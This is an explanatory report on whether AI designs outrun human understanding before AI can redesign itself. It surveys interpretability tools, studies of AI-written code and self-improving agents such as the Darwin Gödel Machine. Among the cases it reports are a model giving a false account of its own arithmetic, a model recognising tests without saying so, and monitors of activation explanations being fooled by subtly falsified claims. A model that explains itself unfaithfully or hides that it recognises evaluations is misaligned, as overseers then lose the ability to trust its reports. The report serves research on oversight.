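# Which comes first: AI designs that people cannot understand, or AI that can redesign itself?

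## The question and its two thresholds

Artificial intelligence (AI) development may cross two thresholds, and it is not obvious which would come first. It crosses the *understanding threshold* when the people responsible for an AI design can no longer explain it, predict what a change to it will do, or repair it. It crosses the *self-modification threshold* when an AI system can invent new designs for itself and adopt the ones that work, without people supplying the ideas or choosing the changes.

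The order has begun to matter in practice because AI companies now use AI for part of the work of building AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of its development work to AI systems, but that no AI can yet design and develop its own successor unaided. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees at least a 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

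### One change to the training code

Suppose a team of engineers trains language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from an enormous number of examples, and uses its current model as a programmer. The model submits a sixty-line change to the team's training code that alters how much each example counts during training. The engineers try it on a small run, and the resulting model reaches the usual test score with a quarter of the usual computation.

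The case is imaginary, but companies compete over gains of this kind. Anthropic calls them compute multipliers. With a multiplier of four, 25 units of computing do the work of 100 (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic expects Claude to discover such multipliers "entirely by itself".

The team follows the change if its engineers can explain why the sixty lines of code work, predict what would happen if someone doubled one of the numbers or trained a model ten times larger, and fix the code if a later run goes wrong. Being able to read the code and report that the score went up is not enough.

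Could the model have invented and adopted the change alone? An engineer may have had the idea of weighting the examples differently, and the model may have only written the code. Or the model may have produced fifty proposals and an engineer picked this one. In either case, a person contributed something that the model might not have been able to. The model did it alone only if it came up with the idea, tested the change, decided to keep it and put it into use.

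### What people write and what training produces

Both questions depend on how developers make a model. Today's leading systems come from *deep learning*, in which a program learns from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, describes the stages. Developers start with a network of simple calculating units in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a *weight*. When the network makes a mistake on an example, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance. *Pre-training* repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Post-training* then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct.

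People write the training program, or at least they used to write all of it. The code, the architecture (how the layers and connections fit together) and the training recipe (which data, in what order, with which rewards) make up the *written design*. Nobody writes the weights, which the training program sets. Someone who has read the whole written design knows exactly how the program adjusts each weight but may still have no idea what any of them does in the finished model.

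The finished model runs inside a *scaffold*, an ordinary program that gives the model prompts, tools and memory and runs it in a loop, so that it can work through a long task instead of answering once. An edit to the scaffold takes effect the next time the program starts. An edit to the training code leaves the existing weights unchanged and affects only later training, which usually produces a *successor*, a new AI system that replaces the one that helped build it. So the model in the example has changed how future training will work but has not, strictly speaking, changed itself.

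### Opaque weights and opaque designs

People who complain that AI design has outpaced understanding may mean either that humans are building systems whose workings they cannot explain, or that AI systems are producing designs that humans cannot follow.

Systems with opaque weights are the familiar case of AI designs that people cannot understand. Even developers often find it hard to predict how and why their models will acquire new capabilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) remarked that people would tend to credit a machine with judgement when its designers and programmers did not fully understand the logic of a decision it had made. He expected such judgements to come from reinforcement, or training by reward.

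With an opaque design, engineers do not understand the sixty lines themselves. They may be able to read every line and still not see why the combination works. Or each change may be clear on its own, but the changes build on one another and arrive faster than anyone can study them.

The two situations overlap, because explaining why a training change works often means explaining what it does to the weights. An engineer may understand the sixty lines as a procedure (for example, count rare examples double) without knowing why weights trained that way turn out better. The same is true of many training methods that people invented, so the problem is not unique to designs that come from AI.

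Which threshold comes first depends largely on what it means to understand a design. If opaque weights are enough to make a design impossible to understand, developers arguably crossed the understanding threshold years ago, well before any model could redesign itself. If people only need to be able to follow the written design, the order is still open. In the definitions below, people "understand" a design when they can explain its written part, predict the effect of changes to it, and repair it.

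### What counts as redesigning itself

*Generative self-modification*, which is not an established technical term, here means that an AI system invents new designs for itself and adopts those that work. "Itself" includes its scaffold and its successor as well as the running model. The word "generative" excludes ordinary training and the automated tuning of settings. Training changes a model's weights, but people write the procedure and set the target. Engineers have long used software to tune settings, for example by trying ten step sizes from a list and keeping the best, but that software only searches options that people have defined. The sixty-line change, if the model devised it, adds an option that nobody had listed.

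Two related terms are easy to confuse with self-modification. Anthropic uses *recursive self-improvement* for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. This report uses the term more loosely, for a repeated process in which each improved AI system helps make the next improvement. That process can run for a long time with people heavily involved, without reaching the self-modification threshold. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) uses *MetaAI* for a pattern in which people specify the starting system, the constraints and the evaluation method, while AI processes propose and test successor designs. Such a system could still qualify as self-modifying, because a person who writes a test in advance shapes the outcome but does not pick the changes that pass, as they would if they reviewed the results and chose a favourite.

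Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked what precisely the word "self" refers to, and the literature has at least two answers.

One meaning of "AI that can redesign itself" is a single program that rewrites itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, coined the term "seed AI" for this. LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion, defines it as a general AI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a related but more limited system, in which coding agents modify their own code. The system scores each new version and keeps a growing archive of versions. It therefore produces many descendants, which is still some way from a single program improving itself in place.

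The other answer is a laboratory of people and AI systems that together produce a successor. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that this is the most direct route to fast recursive improvement. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. If AI takes over these tasks one by one, AI systems will eventually carry out the whole process of improving AI, without any single agent that transforms itself. Drexler thought that combining all of those abilities in one agent would make the engineering harder, because putting components inside a single system doesn't make them simpler.

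Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reached a compatible view by considering human learning. Individual scientists get stuck in their ways, but the scientific community seems able to keep learning without limit. Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists.

The choice between the two pictures may matter less than it seems. Good noted in 1962 that if machines communicated tightly enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". The laboratory picture fits present practice better, and the definitions below assume it. But it needs a restriction, because laboratories of people and machines have always improved their own products, and nobody would call that self-modification by an AI. The laboratory crosses the threshold only when its AI systems could keep producing better successors without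 people supplying ideas or choosing among the results.

### Dartmouth and the intelligence explosion

The idea of a self-improving machine is older than any of this machinery. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people spend two months studying seven aspects of the problem. The fifth, "Self-Improvement", gets three sentences. They say that a truly intelligent machine will probably do things that deserve that name, that some schemes for doing this exist and merit further study, and that it also seems possible to study the question abstractly. The proposal rests on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. On that conjecture, understanding comes early, because people describe intelligence before they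 build the machine. The proposers did not discuss what would happen to the description once the machine began to improve itself, although John von Neumann's work on a "complexity barrier" for machines dates from the same era.

Ten years later, Good (1965) gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) quotes the passage and spells out its steps in *The Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a machine more intelligent than the best that people can design. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is no more intelligent than the best that people can design, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The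 next machine can do the same, and if every machine does what it is capable of, an "intelligence explosion" follows. Chalmers points out that the argument requires intelligence to be comparable between systems, and that disasters, unwillingness or deliberate prevention could stop the sequence.

None of these steps depends on whether the human designers understand what they have made. The argument requires only that people produce a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. They could do this while being able to explain every component, or they could train a vast network and discover afterwards that it was good at designing machines. Chalmers considers another route to human-level AI, a close simulation of the processes in a human brain, and a faithful enough copy would presumably work whether or not anyone could explain how it thinks. Good's conclusion that human intelligence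 would be left far behind describes the world after the explosion, and it is compatible with people having understood everything or nothing when the explosion began.

Good thought that people would have to understand more about the human brain or human thought before they could design such a machine, and he expected theory to make the first one's behaviour "partly explicable". Machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess on what principles. He was therefore forecasting that people would have partial understanding until self-improvement began, and he did not promise any afterwards. This was a reasonable forecast for 1965, but his argument does not imply it, and his 1962 guess of 1978 as the date for all this proved wrong.

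### Four combinations and two paths

An AI project can in principle cross either threshold without the other, so it can be in any of four conditions. The table describes them in terms of the team and its training code.

| | The AI cannot redesign itself | The AI can redesign itself |
|---|---|---|
| **People understand the design** | People supply the ideas or choose the changes, and they can say why each change works. | The model could invent, test and adopt the sixty lines alone. The engineers can still explain them, predict their effects and repair them. |
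| **People do not understand the design** | People still choose the changes, but they keep whatever raises the score and cannot say why it does. | The model can invent and adopt changes alone, and the engineers cannot explain the design that results. |

The columns concern ability and not permission. A laboratory whose AI can redesign itself may still insist that a person approve every change.

A project can move from the top left to the bottom right by two paths. On the first, the engineers stop understanding the design while they are still choosing the changes. The training code fills up with tricks, many of them suggested by AI and each kept because it raised a score, and the design is already opaque by the time the AI can do without human ideas and choices. On the second, the AI becomes able to invent and adopt changes while people can still explain the design. They stop understanding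 it later, perhaps because the changes come too quickly or draw on ideas that people lack. A project might also cross both thresholds at nearly the same moment, or never leave the top left, where some researchers would deliberately keep AI.

The order matters because it determines what people can still do before the second threshold is crossed. If people lose the ability to understand AI designs first, they still decide on every change but approve changes they cannot explain, and the laboratory needs researchers who can work out how those changes work. If AI becomes able to redesign itself first, people can still judge each change on its merits, but it is hard to find enough qualified reviewers to keep pace with the AI.

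## How to tell whether people still understand an AI design

It is hard to tell whether people still understand an AI design, because they can disagree about what has to be understood, who has to understand it, and what counts as understanding. A team can settle the first two and then test itself with tasks that only people who understand the design could do. The understanding threshold concerns the written design and the team responsible for it. The same tasks can also test whether people understand the weights, where they do much worse.

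### Choosing the object and the people

A test of understanding may be about the written design, the weights that training produces from it, or the search that found the design. In such a search, for example, a model might propose fifty changes to the training code, try each one and keep the best. An engineer can fully understand how the search works and still barely understand what it found. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares this with biology, where the basic principles of evolution are straightforward but the organisms it produces are intricate. Simple training algorithms likewise produce complicated models.

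The next choice is who has to understand the object. One engineer can seldom explain a whole modern AI system, so nearly every system would fail a test that required this. A team jointly understands a design if each part has someone on the team who can explain it and the others know whom to ask. The understanding threshold should use this joint standard because it concerns the people responsible. If the team doesn't understand the design, it still matters whether anyone else does, because the team can hire an outside expert but needs new research if nobody understands it.

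Software researchers have started to study the same problem under the name "cognitive debt". *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) collects several definitions. Storey defines it as the erosion of a team's shared understanding of a system. Tavantzis and colleagues define it as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their work requires. The second definition is useful because it ties understanding to work people have to do, so it can be tested.

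### Four tests

The first test is whether engineers can predict the effect of a change before running it. For the sixty-line change to the training code, they would write down roughly how much the test score will rise or fall if they double the extra weight on rare examples. Their predictions have to be more accurate than a default guess such as "it will get slightly worse", which is right about most changes to a well-tuned program.

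People who understand a design should also be able to explain why a part works, not just that it raises the score. For example, they might say that a part helps because rare examples come up too seldom in small training runs for the model to learn from them. This explanation implies that the gain should shrink in longer runs, which somebody can check.

Next, people who understand the design should be able to find and repair a fault in it. A colleague can test this without waiting for a real fault by planting one and timing the search.

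Finally, they must be able to check a proposed change in the time available. Engineers who can check any change, but need a month for each and receive ten a day, understand the design only in principle.

A team can easily pass one test of understanding and fail another. Engineers often predict a large model's error rate by extending a curve through the results of smaller ones, without knowing why the curve has that shape. A team that can explain every result but can't predict any deserves more suspicion, because its explanations may only sound plausible.

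### Finding features and tracing circuits in the weights

Most of the evidence about whether people understand a model's weights comes from *interpretability*, the research that tries to explain what the weights compute. The basic difficulty is that a single neuron, the obvious part of a network to study, often responds to several things that seem unrelated, perhaps because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

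A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for separating these concepts. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its *activations*, the numbers that its units produce along the way. They then train a second, simple network to rebuild each list of activations, x, as a sum of entries from a long dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, which researchers call a *feature*. Each f measures how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt list. It also penalises large values of f, so that only a few features are active at once. The researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature. To test the label, they turn the feature up or down in the running model and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match the label.

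*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that this method could work on a commercial model. The researchers applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features, and found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and deception. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token (a word or piece of a word), and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variation in the originals. But the researchers called their set of features incomplete, and they had no rigorous way to check that the features reflected what the model computes.

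*Circuit tracing* is an attempt to work out how the features in a dictionary affect one another. Lindsey and colleagues used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. They first trained a replacement model, in which 30 million features replace the original neurons. The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt they add error terms that make up the difference. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without trying to explain them. They then calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the answer. The result is a graph, which they simplify by keeping only the strongest links and grouping features with related meanings. The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they test it by suppressing a group of features in that model and checking whether the output changes as the graph implies.

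One of their prompts was a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model correctly completed with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce the answer. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". For that one sentence, people could explain part of what the weights did and predict the effect of a change.

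### How much of a model's behaviour this explains

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The 2026 measurements cannot be combined into a single percentage because they measure different things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of the field, reports that replacement models make the same top prediction as the original model on about half of prompts. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures how much of a traced computation runs through features instead of error terms. Its best method scored an average of 0.617 over 100 prompts, so roughly 62% of the influence on the answer passed through features that people can at least try to read. The method scored 0.902 on a more lenient measure that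 gives credit for partly explained steps.

Both scores somewhat overstate how well the method works. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, and it includes error terms. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that these terms absorb whatever the features fail to capture. In a related kind of circuit, removing the error terms severely disrupts the model, so the readable part is not enough on its own.

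Another approach is to take apart the weights themselves. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into about 10,000 simple components, of which the model needs around 205 at each position in a text. When they switched off the components that their method marked as unnecessary, the model performed as well as the original had after only 8% to 27% of its training, depending on how they switched them off. They also rewrote by hand a part of the model that helps it predict emotions, and the edit had the effect they expected.

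That edit is probably the closest anyone has come to passing the prediction and repair tests on a language model's weights. However, the model has 67 million parameters, nearly 500 times fewer than the 32 billion in Qwen3-32B, which is itself small enough for a research group to run. When the researchers searched harder, they also found combinations of supposedly unnecessary components that would break the model.

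A more optimistic result came out in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than the field had believed. In 2023, he interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports a figure near 90% from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The audit counts what pushes a neuron's activation up separately from what pushes it down.

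Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. He also doubted that labelling neurons could guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron with a harmless meaning may do something else in combination with others. The second objection seems to matter more here. Even if every label is right, a neuron's label only partly explains why that part of the model works, and it does not yet let anyone predict what the model will do.

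Nanda's team had already moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems, a change it announced in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Barez and colleagues report that many behaviours remain unexplained, that the most detailed methods can require too much computation for the largest models, and that monitoring tools can fail on inputs unlike those used to develop them. They also note that two networks can produce the same output through different mechanisms, so a replacement model may contain mechanisms that the original lacks or omit some that it has. Researchers who find no deception in the replacement have therefore learned little about whether the original is deceptive.

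Circuit tracing also takes time, though it is fast by scientific standards. When the method works, Lindsey and colleagues say, a trained researcher usually takes one or two hours to form a clear overall picture of how the model handled one prompt, not counting follow-up experiments.

So people do not understand the weights of any leading model by these tests. They can explain some pieces of behaviour, sometimes very well, and make some targeted changes. Axios reported in September 2026 that leading figures in AI admit they do not fully understand their systems.

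### Fluent explanations

A model's explanation of how it works can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. In the model's actual circuit, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model then combined the two. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately.

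Newer tools produce explanations from a model's activations instead of from the model's own account. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced one such tool. It uses two adapted copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of activations into a paragraph of English, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the paragraph alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the paragraph has to contain information about them.

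The method works on the largest models. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the rebuilt activations account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. It also reports that researchers used the method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 to detect that the model recognised tests without saying so. But the paragraphs contain false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training does not make these less frequent. Claims about the text's general theme are more reliable than specific ones.

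*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether such paragraphs help a monitoring model pick out the true account of an activation. When the competing accounts described other activations, the model picked the true one in all 320 comparisons. When the competitors were equally fluent and described the right activation, but with one, two or four claims falsified, it picked the true one only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is probably because the training rewards whatever separates one activation from another, and a false detail can do that as well as a true one. The title of a second paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), makes the same distinction between identifying an activation and explaining it.

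The tool is still useful. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training makes the paragraphs more useful for predicting the model's behaviour, even as they pick up more unsupported details. A different training signal preserved the usefulness and slowed the growth of errors. But a team should treat every such paragraph, and every comment an AI writes beside its own code, as a hypothesis, and ask what it predicts that a rival explanation would not.

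### Code that an AI wrote

The written design is much easier to understand because it is text that engineers can read. But it is unclear whether they still understand it when an AI has written most of it.

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of newly merged code at Anthropic. The company defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on, according to an account that Fortune (2026) attributes to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Anthropic says many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code by the second standard in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026, though they do not all agree. The company expects Claude's code to be better within a year.

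This opinion carries some weight because it comes from people who work with the code every day, but they also work for the company that sells the tool. It is also only about whether an engineer could understand the code. The engineers responsible for the code may still not understand it, because people can leave even clear code unread.

Oertel and colleagues studied the second question in an experiment with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant solved one small programming task by hand, solved another with a chat model, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults, such as a reversed condition or a number that was off by one, in the code from all three tasks and asked the participants to find them.

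| Code | Planted faults found | Average time per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 37 seconds |
| Produced with the chat model | 80.0% | 60 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds |

The participants therefore understood the AI-assisted code less well than their own, but considerably better than a stranger's. With the AI, they produced code in about 14 and a half minutes, compared with nearly 25 without it. Their weaker understanding added only about half a minute to the later search for faults, so the AI seems worth using on these tasks.

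Writing training code for a leading model differs from the experiment in scale and in how people use AI. Each task in the experiment required a single method, a short named block of code, and some participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the program. Participants also prompted a modest model step by step, whereas engineers at AI companies now hand whole tasks to agents. A study of 54 students by Balepur and colleagues, which Oertel and colleagues describe, suggests that using agents can leave people with a weaker understanding of their code. Students who built a website with a coding agent did substantially worse on questions about their own code than students who used a chatbot.

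Other results depend on how people use the tool. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), participants modified an existing program with or without GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They answered 48% of the comprehension questions correctly with it and 52% without it, not a significant difference. Those who verified the code understood more than those who just accepted it. Shen and Tamkin, whose work Oertel and colleagues also summarise, found that developers learning an unfamiliar code library scored lower on a quiz if they had AI help, especially if they had let the AI write the code. It seems that people who keep trying to understand the code still can when they use AI, but that AI makes it easy to stop trying. Ten of Oertel's participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially.

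Asking engineers whether they understand their code is a weak substitute for testing them. In the same experiment, people who rated their understanding higher tended to find faults faster. But 18 of the 33 who gave ratings said they understood the two kinds of code equally well, although the group as a whole did worse on the AI-assisted kind.

The repair test reveals less about what people understand when the AI also does the repairs. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days. The laboratory passed the repair test, but the episode didn't show whether its people could have passed without Claude. One employee describes days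 when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". To find out what people can do by themselves, a team has to run some repairs without the AI, or at least have an engineer predict the cause before seeing the AI's diagnosis.

The time limit for checking changes is also getting shorter. By Anthropic's count, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company now has an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge, and it warns that human review will become a bottleneck if people cannot keep pace. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. This helps, but a change checked only by an AI does not count as one that people checked in time.

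Even careful reading may not show why a design works, which is the most important question. People can read the programs that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve produces, for example, but as with the sixty-line change, reading a program does not reveal why it works. To find out why the sixty lines help, the team would have to predict the effect of removing each part of the change, then remove the parts one at a time and compare the results with the predictions. Readable source code makes these tests possible.

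### A radio chip that its makers could not explain

Machines have already designed objects whose makers cannot explain why they work. A well-known example is a set of wireless chips that Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton described in *Nature Communications* on 30 December 2024. Such chips contain small metal structures that filter, split or radiate signals. A human designer normally starts from a few familiar shapes and adjusts them. The Princeton group instead trained a network to predict how any given metal pattern would behave, then used a program that repeatedly varied the patterns and kept those with the best predicted performance.

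According to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*, the system took hours to create designs that would take people weeks. The group manufactured a handful, and they worked. The shapes look random, and Sengupta says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

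The meaning of Sengupta's remark depends on what people are trying to understand. They understand the search because they wrote it. They also understand the physics, because the equations for electric and magnetic fields in metal are more than a century old. An engineer can use those equations to calculate what a pattern will do, or how removing a corner would change it, before anyone makes the chip. The group therefore passes the prediction test, although it needs a computer. It can also check a design in the time available, by simulating it or by measuring a finished chip.

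The chip does worse on the other two tests. Nobody can say what a given region of the pattern is for, as an engineer could with a conventional filter. A designer also cannot easily repair a faulty pattern by hand, although running the search again may produce a good one. Whether people "understand" the chip therefore depends on whether a reliable calculation is enough or they also need an explanation a person can hold in mind. For a radio filter, the calculation is probably enough, because the chip has a narrow job and engineers can measure whether it does it. A training recipe is harder to treat this way. No equation predicts what abilities a model will have after training, so a team that cannot explain its recipe cannot rely on calculation instead.

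"Cannot understand" may also mean "have not understood yet". InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, contains a neuron that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and researchers long treated it as proof that networks mix unrelated ideas. Cammarata now argues that the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. It also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. If he is right, the neuron detects a simple feature that researchers had not correctly described. A team that fails the explanation test should therefore record when it failed and how hard it tried.

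### The standard that ordinary software meets

Nearly all software would fail strict versions of these tests. No single person can explain all of a large operating system, and programmers already spend more time working out what code does than on anything else. Even in the tiny programs of Oertel's experiment, people missed a third of the faults in code they had not seen before. If understanding software means that somebody can explain every line and find every fault, people lost that understanding decades ago for reasons unrelated to AI.

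People have also invented training methods that they cannot fully explain, so it would be odd to reserve the word "incomprehensible" for designs that an AI found.

A fairer comparison is with the team's own earlier work. A team could pick twenty recent changes written by an AI and twenty older ones written by people, all of similar size. Within a time limit, engineers would predict what altering each one would do, look for planted faults and explain why the change helps. If they do equally well on both sets, the AI has not made the design harder to understand. If their scores on the AI-written set fall further behind each quarter, the team is moving towards the threshold, even if each change still looks reasonable.

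A model's weights are still harder to understand than ordinary software. When ordinary software puzzles its owners, someone who studies the puzzling part long enough can normally explain it. Interpretability researchers using the best tools of 2025 could explain what a model did on a single prompt only about a quarter of the time.

It also suggests a way to recognise the threshold for the written design. Oertel's participants knew the code they had prompted for better than they knew a stranger's. If the engineers responsible for a training program do no better when tested on it than competent engineers from another company, they no longer have that advantage. This alone does not put them over the threshold, because they can still learn how the program works. They cross it when the AI replaces parts of the program before they can work out why those parts work.

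## How to tell whether an AI can redesign itself

As before, "redesign itself" means generative self-modification. An AI system may be able to rewrite the program around its model but have no way to change the model itself. To tell whether an AI can redesign itself, one therefore has to ask which part of the design it can change and what people still do in the process.

### What the system changes and what people still do

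The table lists five things an AI system might change, ordered by how much of the next system each change can affect. The *improver* is the part of a system that proposes changes. The entries describe typical cases in late 2026.

| What changes | Who supplies the idea | Who judges the result | Who adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Settings** within a range people fixed, such as ten step sizes | People, who wrote the list | An automatic test | The program |
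| **Prompts and scaffold**, such as a new tool for viewing files | AI, in research systems | An automatic test that people chose | The program |
| **The improver**, such as its method of diagnosing failures | AI, in a few research systems | An automatic test that people chose | The program |
| **Training code and data**, such as the sixty-line change | AI or people | Training runs that people pay for | Usually people |
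| **The architecture of a successor**, such as a new kind of layer | AI for some small models, mostly people for leading ones | Training runs, large ones for leading models | Usually people |

Tuning settings does not count as redesign, and *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* makes roughly the same distinction. A new retry count would be weak evidence that an agent redesigns itself, while a new editing tool would be stronger evidence because it changes how the agent does its tasks.

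When people write a test in advance, the AI still chooses which changes to make. Requiring a manager's approval limits what the AI is allowed to do, not what it is able to do.

Mistakes take more time and computing to find towards the bottom of the table. Testing a scaffold edit takes minutes or hours, while testing a training change requires a training run. An architecture that does well in a small model may do less well in a large one. This is probably why researchers have published much more about AI that edits scaffolds than about AI that designs its successor.

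Training may matter more than architecture, though. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that AI systems already create or select training data for next-generation models. They also attribute most past gains in training efficiency to many small changes, and only a few to breakthroughs. An AI could therefore improve its successors a great deal without inventing a new kind of network.

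A laboratory in either of the last two rows crosses the self-modification threshold, which requires AI systems that can keep producing better successors. A system that rewrites only its scaffold can still be doing generative self-modification, but the model inside it never changes.

### Proof before every change

A mathematical proof is the strictest possible test of a change. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who studied mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

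The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and may be quite mediocre. The other searches for proofs. The searcher works from axioms, which are statements it takes as given, and these describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, the rewards on offer and whatever people know about the environment. In Schmidhuber's main example, the machine tries to maximise the reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

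u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each time step, T is the last step, and E is the average over the ways the environment might respond.

The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and gives more time to those with a higher initial probability. It looks for a theorem stating that running a certain rewriting program now leads to a higher u than leaving the code alone. As soon as it finds one, the machine runs the rewriting program. The rewrite can replace the proof searcher, and it can even replace u if the new goal is better by the standard of the old one.

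"Leaving the code alone" includes continuing the search, so its value already reflects any better rewrite the searcher might find later. The theorem therefore shows that the rewrite is an improvement and that the machine should not wait for a better one. This is why Schmidhuber calls the rewrites globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

Some changes should be easy to prove useful. For example, doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines will almost always save more time than the change takes to install. But a proof about the sixty-line change would have to cover how billions of weights turn out after training, and nobody has axioms from which that follows. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because the proof takes too long. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design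 Agent* (2026), no version was feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived. The best-known system to take up the idea then dropped the requirement for proof.

### Testing instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let experiments do the judging. They argue that even an obviously sensible change, such as giving a coding agent a tool for running tests, may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another. Their system therefore tries each change and measures what happens:

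1. The archive begins with one coding agent. It consists of a model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a small scaffold with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files.
2. The system draws a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best odds, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes one new feature for itself.
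4. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a child.
5. The child attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children continue to 200.
6. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python software projects, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents ran on a different model, o3-mini, during the Polyglot tests.

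The original agent could only overwrite whole files. Its descendants gained tools for viewing selected lines and replacing a single passage, and began making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best. Because no person had listed these options or chosen among the descendants, this was generative self-modification at the level of the scaffold.

It is less clear how much the agents gained from being edited by improved versions of themselves. Zhang and colleagues ran three controls to find out. The Polyglot scores here come from a 50-task subset, on which the original agent scored 14%.

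| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The system always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The system always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

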